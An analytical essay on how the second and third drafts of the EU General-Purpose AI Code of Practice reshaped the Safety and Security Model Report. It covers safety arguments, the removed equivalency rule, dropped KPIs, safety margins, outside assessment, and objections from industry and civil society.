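None of these commenters asked for a written argument that a model is safe. CDT Europe came closest when it asked providers to explain their choice of tests, but in the documentation for companies that build on a model. Yet a written argument was the most important addition to the report in December. The Chairs recorded its origin only in their note on the equivalency rule, where they say that they removed the rule and "instead" asked for the reasoning behind the provider's decisions. If the note is a full account, the Code acquired its nearest equivalent to a safety argument because some respondents objected to showing the AI Office their internal documents. But the Chairs may have wanted the argument anyway and found the note a convenient place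 to mention it.

### One report for each model on the market

In the European Commission's second draft, the Safety and Security Report (SSR) became the Safety and Security Model Report. The Chairs said they wanted to "emphasize the model-level nature of these reports" while keeping a clear connection to the Framework. The old name was easy to confuse with "Safety and Security Framework", since the two differ by one word. The first draft also required reports at "appropriate decision points", so a provider might have written several about one model. Under Commitment 5 of the second draft, it would write one Model Report for each model.

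The change of name may have been a response to the confusion that Brundage and Ball described, but the Chairs did not credit anyone with it, and other respondents may well have made the same complaint. The Chairs explained the change only as a way to tell two documents apart, which is not evidence that they were moving away from safety cases.

The new name came with a narrower scope, which the note does not mention. Measure 13 had covered every model with systemic risk that a Signatory developed, while Commitment 5 covered only those it placed on the EU market. A company that trained a very capable model and used it only to speed up its own research would no longer have to produce a report on it. This exception is awkward because the second draft lists automating AI research among the capabilities that could lead to a loss of human oversight, and a company would probably use that capability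 in-house first.

The text was not consistent on this point. Measure 6.3 would have required a provider to document its evidence fully in a Model Report before deploying a model "internally or externally". This might have meant writing the report before the first internal use if the provider later sold the model, but there would have been no Model Report for the evidence if the provider never sold it.

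Some of this was due to haste. The Chairs admitted that they had spent their time refining individual measures rather than making the parts fit together. Commitment 5 cites Measures 9.3 and 9.8, which do not exist. The subjects it gives for them match Measures 10.3 and 10.8, so the numbers were probably left over from an earlier arrangement.

### From results to reasons

Measure 5.1, the first of six measures in Commitment 5, required the detail in a Model Report to be proportionate to the highest risk tier that the model had reached or that the provider expected it to reach. The detail also had to be sufficient for the AI Office to assess the provider's methods. The first draft had required enough detail for "independent assessment", so the Chairs kept the duty that ACT wanted to delete but narrowed it to assessment by the AI Office.

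Providers would also have to explain why the level of detail in their reports was appropriate. For example, a provider might argue that its model was well behind the state of the art and very similar to models already on the EU market. This partly fixes a weakness of the first draft, under which a provider that underestimated a risk could write a shorter report without having to defend its length.

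Measure 5.2 covers results. Providers would report the risk assessments carried out over the model's life, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and discuss the safeguards' limitations. They would also explain any departures from rigorous testing and say whether outside experts had influenced the decision to put the model on the market.

The Chairs attached two indicators to this measure. KPI 5.2.1 was the percentage of identified systemic risks for which the report compared the risk with and without mitigations, with a target of 100%. A provider could raise its score by leaving out risks, but only to a limited extent, because the draft named five that every Signatory had to include: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. The indicator counted comparisons regardless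 of their quality. KPI 5.2.2, which had no target, was the percentage of departures from rigour that the provider had described in technical detail, along with their possible effect on the results.

Measure 5.3 would require a provider's report to include the "reasoning and information used to justify a deployment decision", with a clear chain of reasoning from the evidence to the provider's safety and security claims. The report would also have to state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold.

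In the earlier cyberattack example, testers got useful help from a model in 40 of 100 attempts without safeguards and in 2 of 100 with them. Suppose that the provider's Framework treats the risk as unacceptable above 10 in 100. The provider's claim would be that the model, with its safeguards, is below the unacceptable tier. The number 2 supports this only if several other things are true:

- the test tasks resemble real attacks;
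- the testers tried as hard as a motivated criminal would;
- the safeguards work as well for the public as they did in the laboratory;
- the gap between 2 and 10 is wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the test.

Under the first draft, the provider could report both numbers and leave the AI Office to work out how they were connected. Measure 5.3 would require the provider to explain the connection, so a reader could challenge whichever step in the reasoning looked weakest.

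The conditions would tell the AI Office what to watch for after release, and make it harder for the provider to claim later that nobody could have expected a problem. This provider might write that its conclusion would fail if someone published a reliable way round the safeguards, if the provider gave the model new tools, or if thieves obtained the weights, in which case 40 would be the relevant number. Such conditions limit a claim to a particular setting, which is part of what engineers mean by the context of a safety case.

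In the Chairs' fairly modest example of an adequate justification, a provider could demonstrate that its mitigations brought the risk below the unacceptable tier. The provider would still define that tier, but under Measures 4.2 and 4.3 it would now have to justify in its Framework how it chose the tier and why it expected its safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level with a margin of safety. The full argument would still be spread over two documents, but the provider would have to give reasons in both.

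Measure 5.3 has no KPI, although it is the hardest part of Commitment 5 to do well. The KPIs for Model Reports elsewhere in the draft mostly count evidence. For instance, 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier should be state of the art, and other providers or researchers should have reproduced half of them. A provider could meet all these targets with an argument whose conclusion did not follow. The Chairs warned that a missing KPI might only reflect a lack of time, so its absence here is weak evidence of how much they cared about the argument. It may also be impossible to measure the quality of an argument with a percentage.

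The remaining three measures add material to the report. Under Measure 5.4, a provider would include reports from outside assessors who had reviewed the model before deployment, and from third parties who had reviewed its security. Under 5.5, it would give high-level details of improvements to the model, such as better algorithms, that the AI Office needed to know about to understand how the wider risk landscape was changing. Under 5.6, it would include the technical documentation in Annex XI of the Act. The introduction to Commitment 5 mentions only Section 2 of that annex, so it is unclear whether a provider would also have to repeat the basic description of the model that Section 1 requires.

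Although all this would be a lot of work, Brundage thought in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that large companies could comply with most of the draft's most intensive requirements.

### Deciding whether to proceed

Commitment 13 replaced Measure 14 of the first draft. A provider would still describe in its Framework the conditions under which it would not develop or deploy a model further. The Chairs now specified that these conditions must cover cases where safeguards could not keep a risk below the unacceptable level and cases where safeguards did not deal adequately with a risk below that level. The provider also needed a plan to withdraw a model and fall back on another, unless it had released the model openly.

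The larger change was to how a provider could proceed after deciding to stop. In the first draft, it could either improve its safeguards or present a rigorous cost-benefit analysis. In the second, it would have to put appropriate safeguards in place and then carry out any risk assessments needed to show that the risks were below the unacceptable level. The Chairs still encouraged providers to consider a model's benefits when justifying a deployment (Measure 5.3) and any benefits lost through safeguards (Measure 11.2). But they no longer listed large benefits as a way to proceed after a decision to stop, which removed the contradiction in the first draft.

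The Chairs did not explain this change. Their note on Commitment 13 lists two others: more detail on the decision process and a clarification that nobody outside the company had to approve a decision. The change may not have come from ALLAI's request for a firmer rule on stopping, because ALLAI wanted providers to stop whenever a system posed a systemic risk, and the Chairs let them continue once they had reduced the risk.

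Much of the new detail is in Measure 13.3, on releasing a model in stages. A provider would say whether and how it would stage a release, for example by starting with vetted users and giving others access as evidence accumulated. This fits well with the conditions in Measure 5.3, because a provider could justify a small release first and would need a new argument for a larger one, though the draft does not make this connection explicit.

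### Outside review, delivery and publication

Some respondents asked the Chairs for stricter requirements on outside assessment than those in the first draft, and others asked for no requirement. Providers said there were still few qualified assessors and feared that mandatory assessment would become a "de facto pre-approval regime".

Measure 16.1 was a compromise. A provider would need outside assessors before market placement only for those systemic risks where at least one of two conditions applied:

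- it could not provide sufficient evidence that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market;
- it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk properly itself.

A provider that searched in good faith and found no suitable outside assessor could rely on its own staff, but would have to justify this in the Model Report. It could also reject its outside assessors' conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in the report.

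The first condition resembles a proposal by Brundage and Ball, who wanted evaluators to measure how much risk a new model adds compared with models already available. The resemblance is poor evidence that they influenced the condition, since the preamble to the first draft already reduced the need for comprehensive measures when a new model would have the same capabilities as earlier ones.

The second draft distinguished more sharply between outside testing of the model and outside review of the provider's documents. Sub-Measure 13.7 of the first draft had required a review of the material in the SSR, with outsiders doing the review at higher levels of severity. Under the second draft, outside assessors would test the model, but providers were only encouraged to have outsiders assess their Model Reports as a whole. Providers would have to write an argument for the first time, but no independent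 person would have to check it before release. An outside expert who tested the model's cyber capabilities might never see how the provider had used the results.

After release, providers would give outside researchers access to their models, protect those researchers from legal action if they followed the rules, and add their reports to the Model Report. The Chairs noted that few respondents had objected to this in the first draft. Under one of the new KPIs, providers would grant access within 30 days of a formal request.

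The rule on delivery also changed in the providers' favour. In the first draft, the AI Office would have received the SSR before the provider made its decision. Under Measure 19.4, it would receive the Model Report by the time the model went on the market, and the Chairs merely encouraged providers to send it two weeks earlier. They explained that providers had worried an earlier deadline would imply a need for approval. This is one of the clearest cases of an objection changing the report, because the Chairs identified who objected, why, and what they changed in response. As a result of the change, the AI Office might first read the provider's argument when the model was already available to the public.

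Publication is another clear case. Under Commitment 21, providers could publish "similar documents", such as model cards or system cards, in place of their Model Reports. The Chairs said that providers had objected that the original requirement was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act. ACT had asked for this substitution, but in answer to a question from the Chairs that mentioned cards, so the idea may not have been its own. The Chairs also presented the redaction of sensitive commercial information as a concession, although the first draft had already allowed it.

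The substitution matters because the related KPI mentions only results and mitigations as content for such cards, not the reasoning that connects them to the decision. A provider could therefore comply with Measure 5.3 in the document it sent to the AI Office but publish a card with no argument in it.

### The case against the equivalency rule

The European Commission's second draft gives two reasons for removing the rule that the AI Office must receive the same report the company used internally. Some respondents had said that the rule was onerous or would harm internal decision-making. The Chairs suggested, for example, that legal departments might require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks.

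Both reasons differ slightly from ACT's. ACT objected in principle to giving internal information to an enforcement authority, and complained about the burden mainly in connection with scientific detail. The argument about lawyers may have come from a confidential reply or a provider workshop, or the Chairs may have thought of it themselves.

"Onerous" makes more sense as a complaint about disclosure than about paperwork, since sending the AI Office an existing report is less work than writing another one. A paper for a company's executives might discuss safety alongside revenue, customers and competitors' plans. The company would have had to send all of this to the AI Office or separate the safety material before making its decision. That is a burden, though a company could have reduced it by keeping a separate safety paper from the start.

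The argument about lawyers is better. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model can help with a new kind of cyberattack. If it can, the result will go into the report for the executives and from there to the regulator. A cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody run the test, or at least not without permission. The company would then know less about its own model, which is worse for safety than the regulator having incomplete information.

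But removing the rule would not remove this incentive. Under Measure 5.2, providers still had to report the results of their risk assessments over the model's whole life, and these would probably include the researcher's finding. The AI Office could also request internal documents under the Act, so a company's lawyers would already have reason to worry. Elsewhere in the draft, the Chairs tried to encourage risky questions directly, with a KPI under which larger providers would spend 10% of their research staff's hours on exploratory safety work.

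Besides results, the rule exposed the doubts, disagreements and guesses in the document that executives actually read. The rule would probably have made such documents more guarded, so the Chairs had a fair reason to protect this material, though it differs from the example they gave.

Measure 5.3 restores only part of what the equivalency rule protected. In the earlier example, only the executives learned that the testers had run out of time and that two of them expected a longer test to go worse. Under the second draft, the provider would probably have to report the lack of time, because Measure 5.2 required it to explain departures from rigour and Measure 10.3 required it to report the limitations of its methods. It would probably not have to report the two testers' expectation, which was not a test result and which the company did not use to justify the release. A duty to disclose the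 information "used to justify" a decision tends to produce information that supports it, whereas the equivalency rule would also have covered the unfavourable information the executives had read.

The other safeguards were less direct. Six months after release, a provider would assess whether its Model Report had followed its Framework and contained sufficient evidence, and the AI Office could request the assessment. Staff could use whistleblowing channels. One KPI would give the board's supervisory members at least the information that the company documented for the AI Office. This reversed the equivalency rule, since the AI Office would not necessarily see everything the board had seen.

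The Chairs could have kept more of the protection without requiring identical documents. Measure 16.1 already required providers to record their disagreements with outside assessors. A similar duty to report serious disagreement among a provider's own safety staff would have covered the two testers and left the rest of the executives' paper private. It might also have discouraged some people from disagreeing in writing, which was the respondents' worry.

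### How much the risk standards explain

The Chairs said they aimed to align Commitments 7 to 9 with existing risk management standards, which suited the legal setting. CSIS describes the AI Act as product safety legislation that relies heavily on harmonised standards, and according to the second draft, the Code may serve as a bridge until such standards exist for general-purpose models. Providers would find moving to a European standard easier if the Code already used similar terms.

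Some respondents wanted this too. When asked how to tell whether an evaluation was a good fit and thorough enough, ACT pointed to leading international risk management standards and certifications, such as ISO's. It also recommended familiar risk labels, such as "low", "medium" and "high".

The aim explains the names of these three commitments reasonably well, but the drafters were using two of the three terms before they announced the aim. The survey on the first draft already had measures called "Risk identification" and "Risk analysis".

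The Chairs did not fully follow the standards either. The second draft allowed providers to define risk tiers by a model's capabilities, by harmful scenarios, by expected harm or in several other ways. ACM complained in January 2025 that current practice in risk management required tiers based on both the likelihood and the severity of a harm. The Chairs had a reason to be flexible, since a provider can test a model's capabilities much more easily than it can estimate how often someone will use the model to attack a power grid.

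The aim explains much less about the Model Report. The Chairs stated it in a note on three commitments about risk assessment. The Model Report has a separate commitment, and the Chairs do not mention standards in their note on it. They said they chose the new name to distinguish the report from the Framework. The replacement for the equivalency rule introduced the terms "chain of reasoning" and "safety and security claim(s)" in Measure 5.3, which are closer to the language of safety cases than to the three steps of risk assessment. If the drafters had only been copying the vocabulary of risk management, they could have asked for just the results of the risk evaluation.

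## The third draft, March 2025: targets removed and reporting duties rewritten

The European Commission published the third draft on 11 March 2025. It does not contain "safety case" or "assurance case", even in the safety glossary or the appendices, so none of the three public drafts used either term. The Chairs kept the name Safety and Security Model Report for the document on each model but rewrote most of the rules for it.

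Those rules moved from Commitment 5 to Commitment II.8, which has seven measures and is in the draft's governance part. In the second draft, the Chairs based the report on Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1) of the AI Act. In the third, they replaced Article 53 with parts of Article 56, including the paragraph on regular reporting to the AI Office about how Signatories carry out the Code. They also moved the technical documentation in Annex XI to a separate commitment on record-keeping, which ended the uncertainty over how much of it belonged in the report.

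| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for release | Reasoning from the evidence to the provider's own safety claims | Reasoning that justifies calling the risk acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Limits | Conditions under which the conclusions fail | Conditions under which the reasoning fails |
| Level of detail | The AI Office can assess the provider's methods | The AI Office can understand how the provider applied the Code |
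| External reports | Included | Included or linked, within confidentiality agreements |
| Updates | Reassessment at least every six months | Update after a material change |
| Delivery to the AI Office | By release, preferably two weeks earlier | By release |
| Publication | Report or similar document, with a five-day target | Report or summary, only where necessary |

### Why the targets went

The European Commission's third draft had no KPIs. The Chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told stakeholders not to expect KPIs in the final text either.

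The Chairs gave their reasons in notes on individual measures. In six notes on risk analysis, they called the KPIs vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning a company could reach the number without achieving what it was supposed to measure. They also thought counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers. Some stakeholders had read the KPIs on internal responsibilities as compulsory, which the Chairs said they had never intended.

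None of these notes covers the two KPIs for the Model Report. One of them, KPI 5.2.1, had set a target of comparing every identified risk with and without mitigations. In the European Commission's third draft, providers would make this comparison only "as appropriate". The Chairs explained that a provider cannot always remove a mitigation, for example when it has built an alignment technique into pre-training (the initial, general phase of training).

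This is a fair reason for an exception, but the wording could also cover filters that are easy to switch off for a test. In the earlier cyberattack example, a provider could now argue that it was not appropriate to include the 40 successes without safeguards, the number that matters most if someone steals the model. The Chairs could have avoided this by asking providers to name the mitigations they could not remove.

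The other KPI, on departures from rigorous testing, became a stricter duty. Under Measure II.8.3, every provider would have to document any lower level of rigour, the reasons for it and its consequences for the evaluation.

The Chairs also removed the percentage targets for state-of-the-art and reproduced evaluations. They instead asked larger providers to explain, for each evaluation, why it was state of the art, how accurate it was as a test, how well its results applied outside the test, and whether others could reproduce it. Results sent to the AI Office would need the rigour of a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or a leading journal, although no conference or journal would have reviewed them.

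An official could have checked the old targets by counting. A provider that compared only nine of its ten risks with and without mitigations would clearly have missed the 100% target. Under the third draft, the official would have to decide whether leaving out the tenth was appropriate, and the provider might disagree, so the omission would be harder to penalise. But ten worthless comparisons would have met the old target, whereas the new duties make the provider give written reasons that an official can challenge. The third draft also depends more on the AI Office having staff who can judge the science.

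Measure II.8.3 lists fourteen items to document. Five of them apply only to larger companies, including the explanations of each evaluation's quality. The draft counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover under €50 million or a balance sheet under €43 million. A well-funded start-up with 200 staff and few sales would therefore count as small or medium-sized, however capable its model. It would still have to test rigorously, or agree an alternative with the AI Office, but its report could contain much less evidence that it had done so.

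### The claim a provider has to defend

Measure II.8.2 replaced the second draft's Measure 5.3, which described a "chain of reasoning" from the evidence to whatever safety and security claims the provider used to justify its decision. Under II.8.2, the reasoning had to provide "sufficient justification" that the model's systemic risk was acceptable.

The third draft would require a provider to show that the risk was acceptable by the criteria in its own Framework. Under the second draft, a provider might have argued well but claimed only that its model was no more dangerous than a competitor's. The word "sufficient" matters too, because a provider could satisfy Measure 5.3 with reasoning that was clear but weak.

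The Chairs also dropped the phrase "safety and security claim(s)" and replaced "evidence" with "information and data". These changes made the wording slightly less like that of a safety case, even though the requirement itself became more like one.

Another addition to the argument was a safety margin, which the provider had to explain. The second draft had mentioned margins in its rules for Frameworks and for collecting evidence, but not in Measure 5.3. Under Measure II.4.12 of the third draft, the margin had to allow for:

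- testers failing to draw out everything the model could do;
- general uncertainty about the risk assessment and the mitigations;
- the accuracy of similar assessments in the past;
- improvements to the model after release.

Suppose the provider in the cyberattack example accepts at most 10 successes in 100 and its model scores 2. If real rates have been up to three times those in similar tests, the provider should plan for 6, which leaves some room for later improvements. If they have been up to six times as high, it should plan for 12, which is over the limit, so the argument fails. Providers that could not calculate a margin could use other approaches, such as setting conservative thresholds.

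Providers still chose their own thresholds. The Chairs now wanted risk tiers to be measurable and providers to explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome. In one of their examples, a model reaches the unacceptable tier for cyber offence if it can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. They said the example showed only the structure of a tier and that they did not endorse its content.

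The Chairs deleted the second draft's request that tiers should, where possible, use a scale comparable across Signatories. They said it contradicted the freedom to define tiers differently. This was true, but without a comparable scale, two providers could give equally good arguments for models with very different levels of risk. Tiers also became optional except for four types of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Large-scale illegal discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list. The Chairs wrote that other parts of the AI Act or other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had previously considered for the list.

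### A safety argument or a record of the decision

The second draft had encouraged providers to consider a model's benefits when justifying its release, but Measure II.8.2 of the third draft does not mention benefits. The Chairs explained that they had concentrated on the adequacy of mitigations after feedback about the "complexity of factors that may inform a deployment decision". A company may weigh revenue, a competitor's launch and the cost of delay, but it would not have to explain these factors to the AI Office.

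This changed the purpose of the report. Measure 5.3 had called for the reasoning behind the provider's decision, while II.8.2 mainly required an argument that the risk was acceptable. A provider could decide to release a model for commercial reasons and write a sound safety argument afterwards. It would still have to compare the risk with its criteria under Commitment II.5 and use the comparison to inform its decision, but the Model Report would show little about how much the comparison had affected that decision.

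The report therefore departed further from the first draft's equivalency rule, which would have shown the AI Office what the decision-makers saw. It also became more like a safety case, which a reader can judge by its argument and evidence without knowing what the executives discussed.

The Chairs also narrowed the decisions a provider had to justify. The second draft covered decisions to develop and deploy a model, but the third covered only decisions to make it available on the market. A company that used a model only for its own research would still not have to write a Model Report, but it would have to "consider" notifying the AI Office of significant internal use.

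The new wording largely resolved ACM's complaint that "deployment" was the wrong word for releasing a model. ACM had repeated this complaint in January 2025, so it may have prompted the change. But the Chairs did not mention it, and they could have chosen "making available on the market" simply because it is closer to the Act's language.

The Chairs had already narrowed the general standard for detail in the second draft, and they weakened it again in the third. Providers now only had to give enough detail for the AI Office to understand how they had applied the Code. The long list in Measure II.8.3 makes up for much of this, at least for larger companies.

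Under the new Measure II.8.6, a provider would specify how it intended the model to behave, for example by stating the principles it should follow, how it should prioritise different kinds of instructions, or which topics it should refuse to discuss. The Chairs gave no reason for adding this measure. The specification would help a reader tell whether a model had failed to follow it or had followed a bad specification.

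### Keeping the argument up to date

The second draft had asked providers to reassess each model at least every six months, and some stakeholders thought this meant updating the Model Report just as often. The Chairs removed the fixed cycle to avoid unnecessary work. Under Measure II.8.7, a provider would update its report when it had reason to believe that a material change "materially undermines the reasons for concluding that the model posed acceptable systemic risk".

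This fits well with the conditions in Measure II.8.2, because a provider would have to update its report if one of them were met. Under the six-month cycle, a provider might have rerun tests on schedule without asking whether its original argument still held, although the second draft also required earlier reassessments after major changes.

A fixed date would have been easier to enforce, because the provider decides whether it has reason to believe that something has changed. The Chairs limited this discretion by requiring providers to keep the risks continuously under review and gather relevant information, including from monitoring after release and from their own use of the model.

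The list of possible triggers seems to have been written in a hurry. It includes serious incidents and major improvements in testing, but also "improvements in mitigations", which would normally strengthen the case that a model is safe. An update would have to include, where applicable, an explanation of why nothing material has changed, although a provider would have to write one only if it believed that something had.

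The old cycle also included a check, six months after release, on whether the provider had followed its Framework. The Chairs removed it because many stakeholders, "in particular providers", thought that it and related assessments would create too much paperwork for too little safety. A provider would now assess its adherence when it updated a Model Report, so a provider whose report never needed an update might never do the assessment. The six-month check had been one of the indirect safeguards left after the Chairs removed the equivalency rule.

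The notes on Commitment II.8 mention feedback in connection with the six-month cycle, the comparison of risk with and without mitigations, and the narrower reasons for release. This is good evidence that comments changed the report. The notes do not show whose comments these were, although providers were prominent among the critics of the related adherence checks.

### Outside assessors, the AI Office and the public

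Measure II.11.1 of the third draft required outsiders to assess every identified risk before a model's release, whereas the second draft had required this only for some risks. The measure exempted models "safely derived" from an earlier model, for instance by compressing it, and models at least as safe as one already on the market. A provider could no longer avoid outside assessment by having enough expertise of its own.

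The Chairs delayed this rule until 2 November 2025 because stakeholders still thought there were too few qualified assessors. A provider could refuse an assessor that would not protect trade secrets, even if that left it without one. It would then have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, which would make the safety argument harder to defend.

Under Measure II.8.4, the provider would include or link to the assessors' reports in the Model Report, or explain why there were none. Existing confidentiality agreements could keep some reports out, but Measure II.8.2 still required the provider to tell the AI Office whether and how outside assessors had informed its decision. Assessors would still examine the model and its risks, but the draft no longer encouraged providers to have outsiders review the whole Model Report.

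The AI Office would still receive an unredacted report by the time the model was on the market, and any updated version within five business days of its approval. The Chairs dropped the suggestion that providers send the report two weeks before release, although their note describes no major change to this measure. The Office could learn about a model earlier from a separate assessment of whether the provider's Framework was adequate for it. The assessment would be due within four weeks of the provider notifying the Office that the model met, or would meet, the conditions for systemic risk. It would contain forecasts, early test results and mitigation plans, but no argument for release.

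The third draft made publication conditional, with signatories publishing information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". It did not specify who would decide when publication was necessary. The Chairs said they had made the change to align the Code better with the AI Act. The change also fits the Commission's condition for reporting duties that go beyond the Act. The draft dropped the second draft's target of publishing within five days of release, along with the other KPIs.

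If a provider did publish a summary instead of the full report, the summary would now also have to give the reasons for releasing the model, in addition to test results and mitigations. The public might see fewer documents, but they would include at least an outline of the safety argument.

### How much companies were already doing

The Chairs described publishing Frameworks and Model Reports, or something equivalent, as already common industry practice. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for precedents across the whole safety section of the third draft. They reviewed public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and collected the passages relevant to each measure in Commitments II.1 to II.16. The documents included model cards and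 frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' own policies on the risks of their most advanced models.

Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This makes it harder to argue that the Chairs had invented most of their requirements, and is consistent with Brundage's view that large companies could comply with most of the demanding parts of the second draft. But they did not assess legal compliance, and a relevant passage may fall well short of what a measure requires. A model card with test results and a list of safeguards is relevant to Measure II.8.3, but it may not contain the argument required by II.8.2.

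The overall result also covers sixteen commitments, so it does not show that companies had precedents for the Model Report in particular. Some of the report's contents, such as detailed limitations and unredacted results, were meant for a regulator, and companies may have written similar material without publishing it. A lack of public precedents for those parts would be weak evidence that companies could not produce them.

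## Objections from industry, governments, lawmakers and civil society

Companies that already published something like a Model Report still objected to much of the Code, as did their trade associations and the US government. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act complained instead that the drafters were conceding too much. Most of the objections relevant to the Model Report were about who else would examine a model, when the AI Office would hear about it and how much would become public, and fewer were about what a provider had to write in the report.

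### The argument that the Code exceeded the Act

The commonest objection was a legal one. Critics rarely set it out in full, but their statements fit together into three steps:

1. Elected legislators agreed the Act, so only they can add to it. A code may specify how providers fulfil the Act's duties, but may not create new ones.
2. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It mentions neither a report to the regulator before release nor a compulsory assessment by outsiders.
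3. Measures of that kind therefore exceed the Code's mandate, however useful they might be.

The German association eco, which represents about 1,000 internet companies, called the AI Act a "democratically agreed balance" of interests in its *POSITIONPAPER on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and wanted any additions to go through a legislative procedure. *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), a response to the second draft by the technology trade association CCIA Europe, said that legislators had considered compulsory third-party assessment during the negotiations and explicitly rejected it. If so, they left it out of the Act deliberately, and the Code's drafters were reversing that decision. CCIA Europe did not cite any negotiating text for this claim.

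Lobbyists thought that the Code went further than the Act, and the law firm Freshfields also told clients, in *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, that the first draft introduced obligations not included in the Act.

The main reply is that a regulator cannot check whether a company has assessed and mitigated a risk unless the company has written down what it did. The AI Office can test a model itself, but this would show how the model behaves, not how the provider reached its decision. The Commission accepted extra reporting where it was necessary for compliance, so in its view the first step is too strict and each measure needs its own justification.

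The Model Report does fairly well by this test, because some record of the assessment is clearly necessary. The case for including an argument in it is less direct. From a list of tests and safeguards alone, the Office could see that the provider had acted on a risk and try to judge whether that was enough. But the Act sets no level at which a risk becomes acceptable, so the Office would have to guess the provider's standard. The reply gives much less support to publishing the report, since a regulator can check an unpublished one.

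Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company still had good reason to object to an extra duty in it. Freshfields expected the final text to heavily influence how the Commission interpreted the Act. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) thought that providers who chose another way to comply might face greater scrutiny.

### Compulsory outside assessment

Critics who argued that the Code went beyond the AI Act objected mainly to outside assessment. In March 2025, DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, told Euronews (2025) that the third draft still required third-party assessment before and after release, although the Act did not. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, reported that an executive at Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said in February that the guidelines on third-party testing went too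 far.

Microsoft's five-page paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, made the most detailed argument. The company's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

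Microsoft and eco both relied on Recital 114 of the Act, which they read as letting providers choose between internal and external testing. This is probably the critics' best legal point, because the third draft removed that choice for most new models. But a recital only guides the interpretation of the law. Microsoft itself paraphrased the recital as letting providers choose either kind of testing "as appropriate", and a code could reasonably specify when external testing is appropriate. The second draft took this approach by requiring outside assessors if either of two conditions applied. The third draft's general rule, with its exemptions, is harder to describe as merely specifying what the Act requires.

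Microsoft's proposed amendment used similar conditions to those in the second draft, but changed their effect. It wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment, without requiring it, when three things were all true:

- the model posed additional risks compared with existing models;
- the provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks;
- the provider could find qualified assessors.

If a company with a large safety team trained the most capable model so far, the second draft would have required it to use outside assessors for each systemic risk unless it could show that the risk was no greater than before. Under Microsoft's wording, the Code would not even encourage the company to look for outside assessors, because it had its own experts.

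Microsoft also objected on the practical grounds that there were few expert assessors, the science was young, and nobody had established criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. These are good reasons to delay a requirement or allow exceptions, as the Chairs had done, but they would weaken as the field grew. eco added that providers have the necessary expertise and an interest in minimising risks. The second claim is only partly true, because a company bears only part of the harm if somebody uses its model to attack a hospital.

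The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, by contrast wanted the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, thought that companies were very unlikely to detect some problems in systems they had built themselves. The third draft stated that providers needed no outside input or authorisation to fulfil one of the measures on their Frameworks. Bryson called this false and pointed to Boeing.

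Microsoft and eco wrote about outsiders testing the model, but neither discussed whether an outsider should check the reasoning in the Model Report, where a weak safety argument would be easiest to spot.

### Reporting before release

In *Key Considerations*, Microsoft argued for removing the early written assessment of whether a provider's Framework was adequate for a particular model, because Signatories would already provide information on risks and mitigations in their Model Reports when they released a model. It did not ask the Chairs to remove the Model Report.

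Microsoft's objection to the earlier document was mostly about timing. The assessment was due four weeks after a provider notified the AI Office about a model, when the provider would usually still be training it and would not yet have finished post-training (the later stage that shapes how a model behaves) or the main evaluations. Microsoft thought an assessment at that point would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". eco also found it hard to understand why a provider should submit such a report before the end of development, and wanted a longer deadline.

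They were right that early forecasts can be wrong. But the AI Office would not receive the Model Report until release, so the early assessment was its main chance to learn about a model's expected risks while the provider could still easily change its plans. Microsoft suggested moving the useful parts of the assessment into the Framework and the Model Report, which would have given the Office much of the same information, but later. A shorter document, clearly marked as provisional, would have addressed the complaint and still given the Office early notice.

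When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, warned against "steps that slow approvals", according to Euronews (2025). He did not name the steps in that sentence. The Chairs had said since December that providers did not need approval to release a model, so he may have meant the time needed to prepare the paperwork.

### Trade secrets and security

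CCIA Europe said the second draft would jeopardise companies' trade secrets and confidential information. In March it told Euronews that the third draft's obligations on copyright and transparency still threatened trade secrets. Walker made a similar point in July.

One objection is that a provider's documents describe methods that competitors would like to copy. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a leak would reduce the reward for developing better methods. On this view, the Code should therefore ask only for information that somebody needs.

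Microsoft's examples were unusual model architecture, exact amounts of training data and methods for making synthetic data, all of which belonged in the documentation form for general-purpose models rather than the Model Report. eco was worried about similar details, but also about the "extensive insight" that outside assessors would have into a model.

The strength of the objection depends on who receives the information. Article 55 requires the AI Office to keep information it obtains under that article confidential, including trade secrets. Bryson argued that disclosures to trusted auditors were necessary and "not like publishing", and the third draft let a provider refuse an outside assessor that would not protect its secrets. Publication would do the most damage, but in March the Chairs had already made publication conditional and accepted a summary. They had therefore dealt with most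 of the trade-secret objection to the Model Report before Google repeated the general complaint in July.

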